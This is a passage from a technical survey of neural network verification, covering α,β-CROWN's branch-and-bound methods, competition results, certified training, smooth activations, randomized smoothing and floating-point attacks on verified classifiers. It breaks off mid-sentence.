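Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that α,β-CROWN's bound sometimes falls after a split, even though each child covers only part of its parent's inputs, which should raise the bound. This happens because the slopes the verifier finds for a child can be worse than those it found for the parent. The verifier is still sound, because the parent's bound also holds for both children. Such falls were uncommon, occurring in at most 0.3% of splits on four of their five networks and in 3.4% on the fifth.

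Ren and colleagues' tool, BMINER, uses this regularity to save time. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split, but BMINER fixes several neurons at once and skips the sub-problems in between. If the resulting bound is positive, it works back to find how few splits were enough. A second version predicts where the bound will become positive from how fast it has been rising. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

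### Multipliers for the splits

In the running example, turning h₂ on only shortens the interval for x. With more inputs, the condition that a neuron is on usually cuts the box at an angle. The simple formula for the minimum of a linear function over a box then no longer accounts for the condition.

β-CROWN, the part of the verifier that handles splits, gives each one a multiplier β that can't be negative. If a neuron with pre-activation z is on, then z ≥ 0, so subtracting βz from the margin can only lower it. Any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin in that case. If the neuron is off, β-CROWN adds βz instead.

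Suppose the margin in one case is 0.5 + x₁ + x₂, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the neuron that is on has pre-activation x₁ + x₂. Ignoring the split gives a lower bound of −1.5. With the multiplier, the expression to minimise is

0.5 + (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂)

Its minimum over the box is 0.5 − 2|1 − β|, which equals the true minimum, 0.5, at β = 1. A verifier can stop before reaching β = 1, since any β strictly between 0.75 and 1.25 gives a positive bound.

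The verifier uses gradient ascent to tune α and β together, and resets any negative β to 0. The running example doesn't need the β multipliers. Even if the verifier kept the whole interval from −1 to 1 in both cases, it could set every β to 0 and still get bounds of 0.7 and 0.2.

### Choosing the neuron

A good choice of neuron can save thousands of splits. BaBSR, a common rule, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB tries the most promising splits and compares the resulting bounds, which takes longer per choice but usually leads to fewer sub-problems.

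Li and colleagues propose a rule based on the input where the linear bound is lowest. If that input isn't a real counterexample, some neuron's relaxation must be too loose there. The rule multiplies the gap between each neuron's upper line and the true ReLU at this input by the neuron's coefficient in the bound. It excludes neurons that use the lower line, because gradient ascent can already adjust that line's slope.

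They tested all three rules inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the average number of branches, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

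The new rule was fastest only on the deep network. FSB was fastest on the other three networks and needed the fewest branches on all four. A few very hard problems dominate these averages. On the wide network, for example, the median number of branches was between 3 and 5 for every rule.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the coefficients from the bound with the network's own gradient at the same input. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 310,939 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 695,209 on the wide one. The network's gradient is zero at any neuron that is off at that input, so the rule ignores the neuron even if its relaxation is causing the failure. The coefficient in the bound accounts for the neuron's whole range.

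Their rule can miss the right neuron, as it does in the running example. A linear function over a box is lowest at a corner, so the rule measures the gap at x = −1 or x = 1. The upper line for h₂ is exact at both points, so h₂ scores zero, and h₃ also scores zero because it uses the lower line. Measuring the gap at the centre of the box, x = 0, would correctly pick h₂. The problem should be rarer with many inputs, because a corner of the box then seldom takes a given neuron to the end of its range. Li and colleagues also tried the centre, which led to about 50% more branches on the wide network.

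### Adding inequalities

Cutting planes can tighten a bound without a split. In the previous section, adding the inequality 3h₂ ≤ x + 1 + 2h₃ to a linear program proved the running example robust. GCP-CROWN, another component of α,β-CROWN, adds such inequalities to bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier.

Call the multiplier γ. The expression 3h₂ − x − 1 − 2h₃ is never positive for the real network, so adding γ times this expression to the margin can only lower it. At γ = 4/3, the h₂ terms cancel, and with them the source of the error:

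m(x) ≥ 0.367 − 0.333x + 3.333h₃

Replacing h₃ with its lower line at α = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2 for every x, which is the exact minimum. Even α = 0 gives a bound of about 0.03, which is enough for a proof.

The difficulty is finding useful inequalities. GCP-CROWN took them from a mixed-integer solver, which is slow on large networks. BICCOS, a later component, derives them from sub-problems that the verifier has already discarded. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron A on and neuron B off. If a_A and a_B are the variables that equal 1 when these neurons are on and 0 when they are off, the inequality

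a_A − a_B ≤ 0

excludes this combination everywhere else in the search. It also excludes many fractional values, such as a_A = 0.8 with a_B = 0.3, so it can tighten bounds before the verifier splits on either neuron. BICCOS tries to drop conditions that the original proof didn't need, since an inequality about fewer neurons excludes more.

The conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues store in Marabou contain the same kind of information, but a logic solver, rather than gradient ascent, processes them. Their method works with any branch-and-bound verifier. They used it when searching for the largest safe radius, splitting an input box, and looking for a minimal set of input features that guarantees a prediction. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, also learns conflicts during its search, as modern logic solvers do.

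Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses a linear bound to discard part of a sub-problem. On the running example with α = 0, the bound is −0.3 − x, which is positive for every x below −0.3, so any counterexample must lie between −0.3 and 1. The verifier can then recompute its lines on this shorter interval, which raises the best bound from −0.8 to about −0.26.

Clipping again with α = 0 leaves only the inputs from about 0.37 to 1. On that interval h₂ is always on, so α = 1/2 gives a bound of 0.2 and completes the proof without splitting. The value α = 1/6 gave the best bound on the original interval, but it makes the linear bound flat at −0.8, so clipping with it would remove no inputs. According to the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues, Clip-and-Verify can reduce both the problem size and the running time by over 50% when proving that a neural controller is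 stable.

### Results in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 points and settled 2,575 instances, while NeuralSAT scored 1,430.2 and settled 2,437. The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' figures for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool.

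| Place | Tool | Score | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs, slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT relies mainly on zonotopes and also splits on inputs or neurons.

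NeuralSAT settled 89% of the instances in the safeNLP benchmark but scored zero there because the organisers marked 86 of its other answers as incorrect. Without those penalties, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

SuperSimple tunes slopes as α-CROWN does but never splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much tuned bounds can prove without splitting. The next table counts only proofs, not counterexamples.

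| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 161 | 418 |
| ReLUSplitter (artificially unstable neurons) | 28 | 96 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 0 | 139 |

Tuned bounds prove almost all the true properties on MalBeWare, but fewer than half on most of the other benchmarks. The zero for TinyImageNet overstates the difference, because the benchmark's designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programs, so splitting may not account for all the extra proofs.

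ReLUSplitter measures the effect of kinks more directly than the other benchmarks. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. Any extra difficulty must therefore come from how the network represents the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, some of which use the original networks.

### How large the networks and perturbations are

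α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It left 209 instances open overall, and 190 of them came from five sets of image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Open instances |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 77 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 40 of 200 |
| CORA | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 28 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 23 of 200 |
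| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 22 of 60 |

The vision transformers are tiny, but α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor refute more than a third of their instances. Each colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The designers removed instances that were easy to prove or refute, so α,β-CROWN would have done better on a random sample of images. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

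By contrast, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, despite its 138 million parameters, though some of these properties let only one pixel change.

The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an object classifier withstands camera movements. It also includes very small perturbations, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances.

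A verifier can settle most of a benchmark's instances without proving robustness on any of them, as happened on the Traffic Signs benchmark. Its networks round the numbers between layers to 1 or −1, which introduces jumps as well as kinks. α,β-CROWN settled 36 of the 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved robustness on any instance.

### Gradients of bounds in training

Certified training also uses the gradient of a bound. It replaces the margin in the training loss with a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. Automatic differentiation computes the bound's gradient with respect to the weights, and each training step changes the weights to raise the bound. A network trained this way is more likely to have margins that a verifier can prove positive.

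Training with intervals, the loosest bounds, often gives more provable robustness than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to two properties of the tighter bounds. They can jump when the weights change slightly, and they can be very sensitive to the weights even where they don't jump.

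DeepPoly's rule for choosing α can cause such a jump. The rule sets α to 0 if a neuron's pre-activation range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. In the running example with c = 1.7, replace h₃'s usual bias of −0.5 with b, so that its pre-activation, x + b, ranges from b − 1 to b + 1. As training raises b past 0, α switches from 0 to 1 and the lower bound drops from −1.3 to −5.3.

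The network barely changes at that point. Its true minimum margin stays at 0.7, and the interval bound stays at −3.3. The gradient of DeepPoly's bound does not reflect the drop. The bound's slope in b is 0 just below that point and 6 just above it, so a training step based on the gradient would never lower b to avoid the drop.

Tuning α by gradient ascent removes this jump but adds computation to every training step. Even then, the bound depends on the weights in a complicated way, because the slope of each upper line, u/(u − l), changes with the weights of all the earlier layers, and the backward calculation multiplies these slopes together.

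Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) propose a different remedy in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They add small random changes to the weights and train on the average loss, which turns a jump into a steep but continuous slope. If b in the example varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average bound has a slope of about −13 at b = 0. Training would then lower b, away from the drop.

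One version of their method estimates this slope from values of the loss alone, which takes many evaluations. Another version needs less computation because it averages the gradients at several randomly changed sets of weights. Averaging can smooth out sudden changes of slope, but it can't detect the jump in this example. Half of the gradients would be 0 and half would be 6, so their average would be 3, which still points towards the drop.

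Tight relaxations with smoothing gave better certified results than earlier methods on the same architectures in many of the settings that Balauca and colleagues tested. This supports the view that tight bounds are useful and that the trouble came from optimising them.

Interval bounds remain common in training because they take little computation and are easy to optimise. The networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss from interval bounds with the loss on adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN then verifies the trained network with much tighter bounds. Ladner and colleagues list the results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" marks a version with wider layers.

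| CIFAR-10 network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| ε = 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| ε = 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network is more accurate on unaltered images, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for fewer of them. Its true robustness is between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the images that timed out are robust. The narrower network's range is 66.04% to 72.62%, so either network could be the more robust one.

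## Would a smooth activation function make verification easier?

A smooth activation function avoids the abrupt changes of slope at a ReLU network's kinks. If the activation function's second derivative is bounded, the network's gradient can change only gradually, so the gradient at one input can be used to bound how far the margin can fall nearby.

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᵗᶻ)/t

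The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 around z = 0, and a larger t makes the rise sharper. The second derivative is largest at z = 0, where it equals t/4. Softplus always lies above ReLU, by at most ln(2)/t.

### A bound from the curvature

With several inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues measure the curvature in different directions. Suppose that no eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian is below −K at any input. Taylor's theorem then gives

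m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) + ∇m(x₀)·δ − (K/2)‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, this bound starts from the actual gradient at x₀ and allows for the slope getting worse with distance.

Suppose we replace every ReLU in the running example with softplus at t = 10. The second derivative of each neuron is then at most 2.5. Only h₂ has a negative weight, −4, so the margin's curvature is at least −10 (the true minimum is about −9.6). With K = 10, the last term subtracts 5 at distance 1.

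With c = 1.7, four evaluations of the margin and its slope are enough to prove the smooth network robust, because the certified intervals cover the box:

| Input | Margin | Slope | Certified part of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −1 to −0.555 |
| 0 | 1.43 | −0.96 | −0.639 to 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.153 to 0.853 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.96 | 0.642 to 1 |

The Lipschitz certificate also needed four evaluations for the ReLU version, so knowing the curvature saves no evaluations here. At x = 0, the curvature bound gives a safe radius of 0.447 for the smooth network, which is smaller than the 0.476 given by the Lipschitz certificate with a steepest slope of 3.

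### Finding the nearest adversarial example

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use the curvature limit to turn the search for a counterexample into a convex problem. For a number η between 0 and 1/K, let

D(η) = the minimum over all x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + η m(x)

The Hessian of this expression is the identity matrix plus η times the margin's Hessian. Since η is at most 1/K, no eigenvalue is negative. The expression is therefore convex, and gradient descent finds its global minimum.

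On the decision boundary the margin is zero, and the expression equals half the squared distance from x₀. D(η) cannot be larger than that, so every point on the boundary is at least √(2D(η)) from x₀. In the example, η = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.505, slightly better than the one-point bound.

If the minimum lies on the decision boundary, it is the nearest adversarial example, and the certificate is exact. A similar argument applies to finding the lowest margin within a given Euclidean distance. In these cases, gradient descent finds a minimum that is provably the lowest, which it can't do on a general network.

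Verification with a smooth activation depends on a good value for K. For a network with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi calculate K from the weights and the range of the activation's second derivative. That range is 0 to 0.25 for softplus with t = 1, −0.096 to 0.096 for sigmoid, and −0.77 to 0.77 for tanh. In deeper networks, the Hessian is a sum with one term per hidden layer, and each term contains the square of the Jacobian from the input to that layer. They bound these Jacobians by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, and this bound is as loose here as it is for Lipschitz constants.

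They therefore add the curvature bound to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows the penalty's effect on sigmoid networks trained on MNIST with adversarial examples. The third column gives the largest curvature they found at test images, averaged over pairs of classes. The last column gives the share of test images proved robust within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

| Layers | Penalty | Curvature found | Proven limit | Proved robust |
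|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 7.2 | 72 | 95.0% |
| 3 | none | 19 | 3,295 | 0% |
| 4 | none | 87 | 343,582 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 93.4% |

Smoothness alone was enough for the two-layer networks, but the deeper ones needed the penalty. These proofs cover only the rival class with the second-highest score, so they are weaker than proofs that cover all nine rival classes.

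With stronger penalties, the method found the provably nearest adversarial example for 44% of test images on a two-layer network, 23% on a three-layer one and 20% on a four-layer one. Without a penalty, it did so for at most 2.2%. The strongest penalty lowered the four-layer network's accuracy on unaltered images from 98.2% to 95.2%.

When networks were trained without a penalty, the curvature certificate gave larger radii than CROWN's linear bounds only on two-layer networks. On a two-layer sigmoid network, the average certified radius was 0.485 with the curvature certificate and 0.284 with CROWN. On a four-layer sigmoid network, it was 0.005 with the curvature certificate and 0.195 with CROWN. Training the four-layer network with a penalty of 0.01 raised the average to 1.05 with the curvature certificate and 0.41 with CROWN.

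### Why there is no direct version for ReLU

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero inside a linear region and doesn't exist at a kink. In the running example, no finite K is large enough, because the slope drops from 1 to −3 at x = 0, a change of 4 over an arbitrarily short distance. Someone who sampled the curvature would still find zero almost everywhere and might wrongly conclude that K = 0, which would mean that the margin never falls below its tangent.

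Only kinks that bend the margin downwards cause this problem. The kink at x = 0.5 bends it upwards, which can only help a lower bound.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi avoid the problem by bounding each unstable neuron with parabolas instead of lines. For h₂, the upper parabola is (x + 1)²/4. It touches the ReLU's graph at both ends of the range, and its value at the kink is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the triangle's upper line. On an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, using parabolas raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.59.

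### Smooth functions can still mislead an attack

The smooth version of the running example has almost the same shape as the original. At x = −0.5 its slope is 0.97, compared with 1 for the ReLU version, so gradient descent from there still moves left.

With c = 1, the smooth network has counterexamples around x = 0.5, where the margin is about −0.09. An attack that starts at x = −0.5 ends at x = −1, where the margin is 0.07. The peak between the two valleys has moved from x = 0 to about −0.11, so about 45% of random starts fail instead of half.

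Smoothing also changes the function. With c = 1.2, the ReLU network has counterexamples, but the smooth network's lowest margin is 0.11, so it has none. Replacing the ReLUs can raise the margin by up to 7 ln(2)/t, or 0.49 for t = 10. A proof about the smooth network therefore applies to the original only if it shows that the smooth margin stays above 0.49.

A larger t makes the two networks more alike but also raises the curvature limit. With t = 100, the margins differ by at most 0.05 in that direction. But K is then 100, and the one-point certificate at x = 0 for c = 1.7 shrinks from 0.447 to 0.17. The Lipschitz certificate improves to 0.56 because the steepest slope is still 3 and the margin at x = 0 is higher. As t grows further, the curvature certificate approaches zero.

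### Smooth activations in training

Singla and Feizi proved that a two-layer softplus network trained with their method was robust on 69.8% of MNIST images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The best ReLU network of the same size, trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on linear and interval bounds, reached 45.0%. But the two networks differ in activation, training and certificate, so the comparison doesn't show how much smoothness contributes.

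Their tables also contain a fairer comparison, between softplus and ReLU networks of the same size that were both trained with CROWN-IBP. The ReLU networks had higher certified accuracy in all nine pairs across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The advantage of softplus in the first comparison therefore appears to come from controlling the curvature, which isn't possible with a ReLU network.

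Smooth activations have been studied separately for adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie and colleagues argued that ReLU weakens such training because its abrupt changes of slope give the attack poor gradients. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier's accuracy under attack from 33.0% to 42.3%. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Adversarial Overfitting* (2021), Singla and colleagues found a similar benefit from leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a smaller change of slope than ReLU. This suggests that a gentle change of slope matters more than smoothness itself.

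These results concern accuracy under attack, which can be high even when a verifier cannot prove that any image is robust. In Singla and Feizi's tests, a three-layer sigmoid network trained on PGD examples correctly classified 96.1% of test images under a PGD attack with radius 0.5, but the curvature certificate did not prove robustness for any of them.

### Exactness becomes harder

Splitting a ReLU at its kink gives two linear pieces, but no finite number of splits can divide a sigmoid or softplus neuron into linear pieces, because it is curved everywhere.

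This raises the question of whether any algorithm can always give the right answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects it to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided it uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical terms such as "for every". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when statements may also use the exponential function, and the question remains open.

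One direction of the connection is simple. The equation y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to

(eˣ + 1)y = eˣ

so a formula with exponentials can describe an entire sigmoid network. If Tarski's problem has a positive answer, verification of sigmoid networks is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The same method works for tanh, and for softplus with a rational t.

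For the other direction, Isac and colleagues show that a verifier could be used to decide statements with exponentials. They first construct a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x)

A verification query can express the inverse of an activation function by requiring a neuron's output to be x and using the neuron's input as the result. With logarithms, the query can also express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The proof needs the term ln(1 + x), which comes from a less common activation function, NLReLU. The equivalence therefore holds for queries that combine sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, but not necessarily for networks with sigmoid alone. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable.

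The open question matters less in practice than it may seem, because a verifier can split the perturbation set into ever smaller boxes, on which suitable bounds become arbitrarily accurate. If the minimum margin is positive, the verifier eventually proves it, and if it is negative, the verifier eventually finds a counterexample. It can run forever only when the minimum is exactly zero. According to Isac and colleagues, the problem is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks when the answer may be wrong by a small fixed tolerance, so by this measure neither type is easier in the worst case.

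PyRAT's developers make the same distinction in Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition. They describe the tool as complete for ReLU networks, although it also supports sigmoid and other activations.

### Bounding and splitting a curve

A verifier can enclose a smooth neuron between two straight lines, as it does with an unstable ReLU. Softplus curves upwards, so the upper line joins the ends of its graph over the neuron's input range, and the lower line is a tangent.

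In the smooth example with t = 10 and c = 1.7, the upper line for h₂ lies 0.43 above the curve at x = 0. The best linear lower bound on the margin is about −0.53, which does not prove robustness. Splitting h₂ at zero reduces the largest gap to 0.044 on each side and raises the bound to 0.47, which proves the network robust. The true minimum margin is 0.61. For the ReLU network, the same split removes the gap completely and gives the exact minimum of 0.2.

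A verifier can split a smooth function at any point, whereas the only sensible place to split a ReLU is zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which calculates good splitting points in advance. For each possible input range, it looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines bounding the function above and below, and stores the result in a table. Building the table takes between 49 and 112 seconds for networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU (a smooth activation common in language models), and the verifier can reuse it for every image.

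GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. It estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, using saved linear bounds that relate the neuron directly to the input. An older rule, designed for ReLU, leaves out part of the linear bound, which makes its estimates less accurate on curved functions.

The next table shows the number of CIFAR-10 images proved robust when each colour value could change by up to 1/255. Every network had four layers of 100 neurons and was trained adversarially. For each network, Shi and colleagues removed the images that plain CROWN could prove or PGD could refute, then kept 100 of the rest.

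| Activation | No splitting | Older rule, split at the midpoint | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Splitting clearly helps with smooth activation functions too, but the method still has limits. On networks with 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB proved 24 images robust with sigmoid, 22 with sine and 39 with GELU. On one MNIST network with nine layers of sigmoid neurons, it proved 62 of 100 images robust both with and without splitting, although up to 92 might be robust because PGD found no adversarial examples for them. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness.

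The table doesn't rank the activation functions, because each network has its own set of hard images. Four small vision transformers allow a more direct comparison, since they contain both ReLUs and smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials. On one of them, the verifier verified 3 images without splitting, 70 when it split only on ReLUs, and 72 when it could split on anything. On the other three, splitting on the smooth operations also added only one or two images. Nearly all the benefit of splitting in these networks therefore came from the ReLUs. That may be because a ReLU becomes exactly linear after a split, or because the ReLUs had the loosest bounds before splitting.

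Ladner and colleagues list GenBaB among the components of α,β-CROWN, so the leading verifier treats both kinds of activation within the same branch-and-bound search.

### Smoothing by random noise

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier smooth without changing its activation functions. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The original network may have kinks, jumps or any other irregularity. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the method's standard robustness guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

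Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate, and the original network classifies a noisy copy of x₀ correctly with probability p > ½. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the centre of the noise moves with it. We want to know how far this can lower p.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst case is a network that is right on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and wrong on the other. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. To give probability p at x₀, the boundary must lie at distance sΦ⁻¹(p) from x₀, in the direction of the attack. After the move, the probability of a correct answer is

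Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s)

This stays above ½, and the smoothed classifier stays right, as long as

‖δ‖ < sΦ⁻¹(p)

In the running example with c = 1.2, the ReLU network is wrong only for x between 0.4 and 0.6. With s = 0.5, noise around x = 0 lands in that interval about 9.7% of the time, so p is 0.903 and the certified radius is 0.65. The original network has a counterexample at distance 0.4, which is within that radius. This is consistent with the certificate because it applies to the smoothed classifier, for which the wrong answers between 0.4 and 0.6 never form a majority. The certificate does not guarantee anything about the original network used without the noise.

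Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. Singla and Feizi used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit on p is only about 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8s. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify.

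They also prove that smoothing limits curvature. For a function that is 1 where the original classifier chooses a given class and 0 elsewhere, the Hessian of its average over the noise has eigenvalues between −1/s² and 1/s². At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, smoothing with the best of three noise levels proved 93.8%, 94.0% and 93.7% of images robust for sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers, respectively. Their own training and certificate gave 95.6%, 95.0% and 93.4%. The smoothing results hold only with high probability, while the curvature results hold with certainty, though again for one rival class.

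The main advantage of randomized smoothing is that it works on networks too large for other certificates, because it needs only their predictions. But it certifies a Euclidean ball, which needs a much larger radius to contain a box. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so to guarantee robustness when each can change by up to 8/255, the certified radius must be at least 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

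## Do the proofs hold for the network as a computer runs it?

The proofs described so far, for both ReLU and smooth networks, apply to networks that compute with real numbers. A computer rounds the result of every operation, to about 7 significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic or 16 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding in the verifier can lead it to accept a false property, and rounding in the deployed network can create a counterexample that the real-number network doesn't have.

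Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose that c = 1.5 + 2⁻²⁴ in the running example, or about 1.50000006. The minimum margin is then 2⁻²⁴, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust. At that input, the network adds three numbers: its output bias c − 1, h₁ = 1.5 and −4h₂ = −2. A 32-bit computer can store all three exactly, but their sum depends on which two it adds first:

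| Added first | Result of first addition | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and −4h₂ | −0.5 (exact) | 2⁻²⁴ |
| bias and h₁ | 2 (rounded) | 0 |
| bias and −4h₂ | −1.5 (rounded) | 0 |

A margin of zero counts as a counterexample, so the network is robust in the first order but not in the other two. With c = 1.7, the minimum margin is 0.2, and it stays well above zero in every order.

If this sum were the input to another ReLU, the order of addition would also determine whether that neuron is on or off. The switch would change the neuron's output by only 2⁻²⁴, because ReLU is continuous. This difference matters only if later layers magnify it or the final margin is already close to zero.

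### Counterexamples to proved properties

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for counterexamples to properties proved by MIPVerify, a complete mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Jia and Rinard attacked two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST with ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. They ran each network with five implementations of convolution, which add the same numbers in different ways.

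An ordinary test image usually has a margin far larger than any rounding error, so Jia and Rinard constructed borderline cases:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an input in the box around the darkened image where the margin was almost at its minimum.
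3. They randomly changed small patches of that input by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and kept each change that lowered the margin computed by the implementation under attack.

They accepted a counterexample only if it lay within ε of the darkened image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows how many of the 32 images from each dataset they successfully attacked.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
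|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the other algorithms but has larger rounding errors. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin after step 2 was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, the network misclassified the input before step 3.

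The fluctuations that the attack exploits came from rounding errors in the sums inside the affine layers, not from kinks. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off.

The 82 successes came from images adjusted to the edge of robustness, so they don't indicate how often a proof fails for ordinary images. A looser verifier, such as CROWN, would have avoided these errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones.

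### Networks built to mislead a verifier

A loose bound gives no such protection if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two classes. The first has a fixed score of 10⁻⁷, and the second's score is the output of a ReLU. They chose the ReLU's bias so that its pre-activation never rises above zero in the box. CROWN proved that the ReLU was always off, so the first class should always win. But on all five implementations, they found inputs for which rounding raised the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would make this difference look like an ordinary margin.

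Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used a rounding error as a switch. One neuron in their network computes

ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

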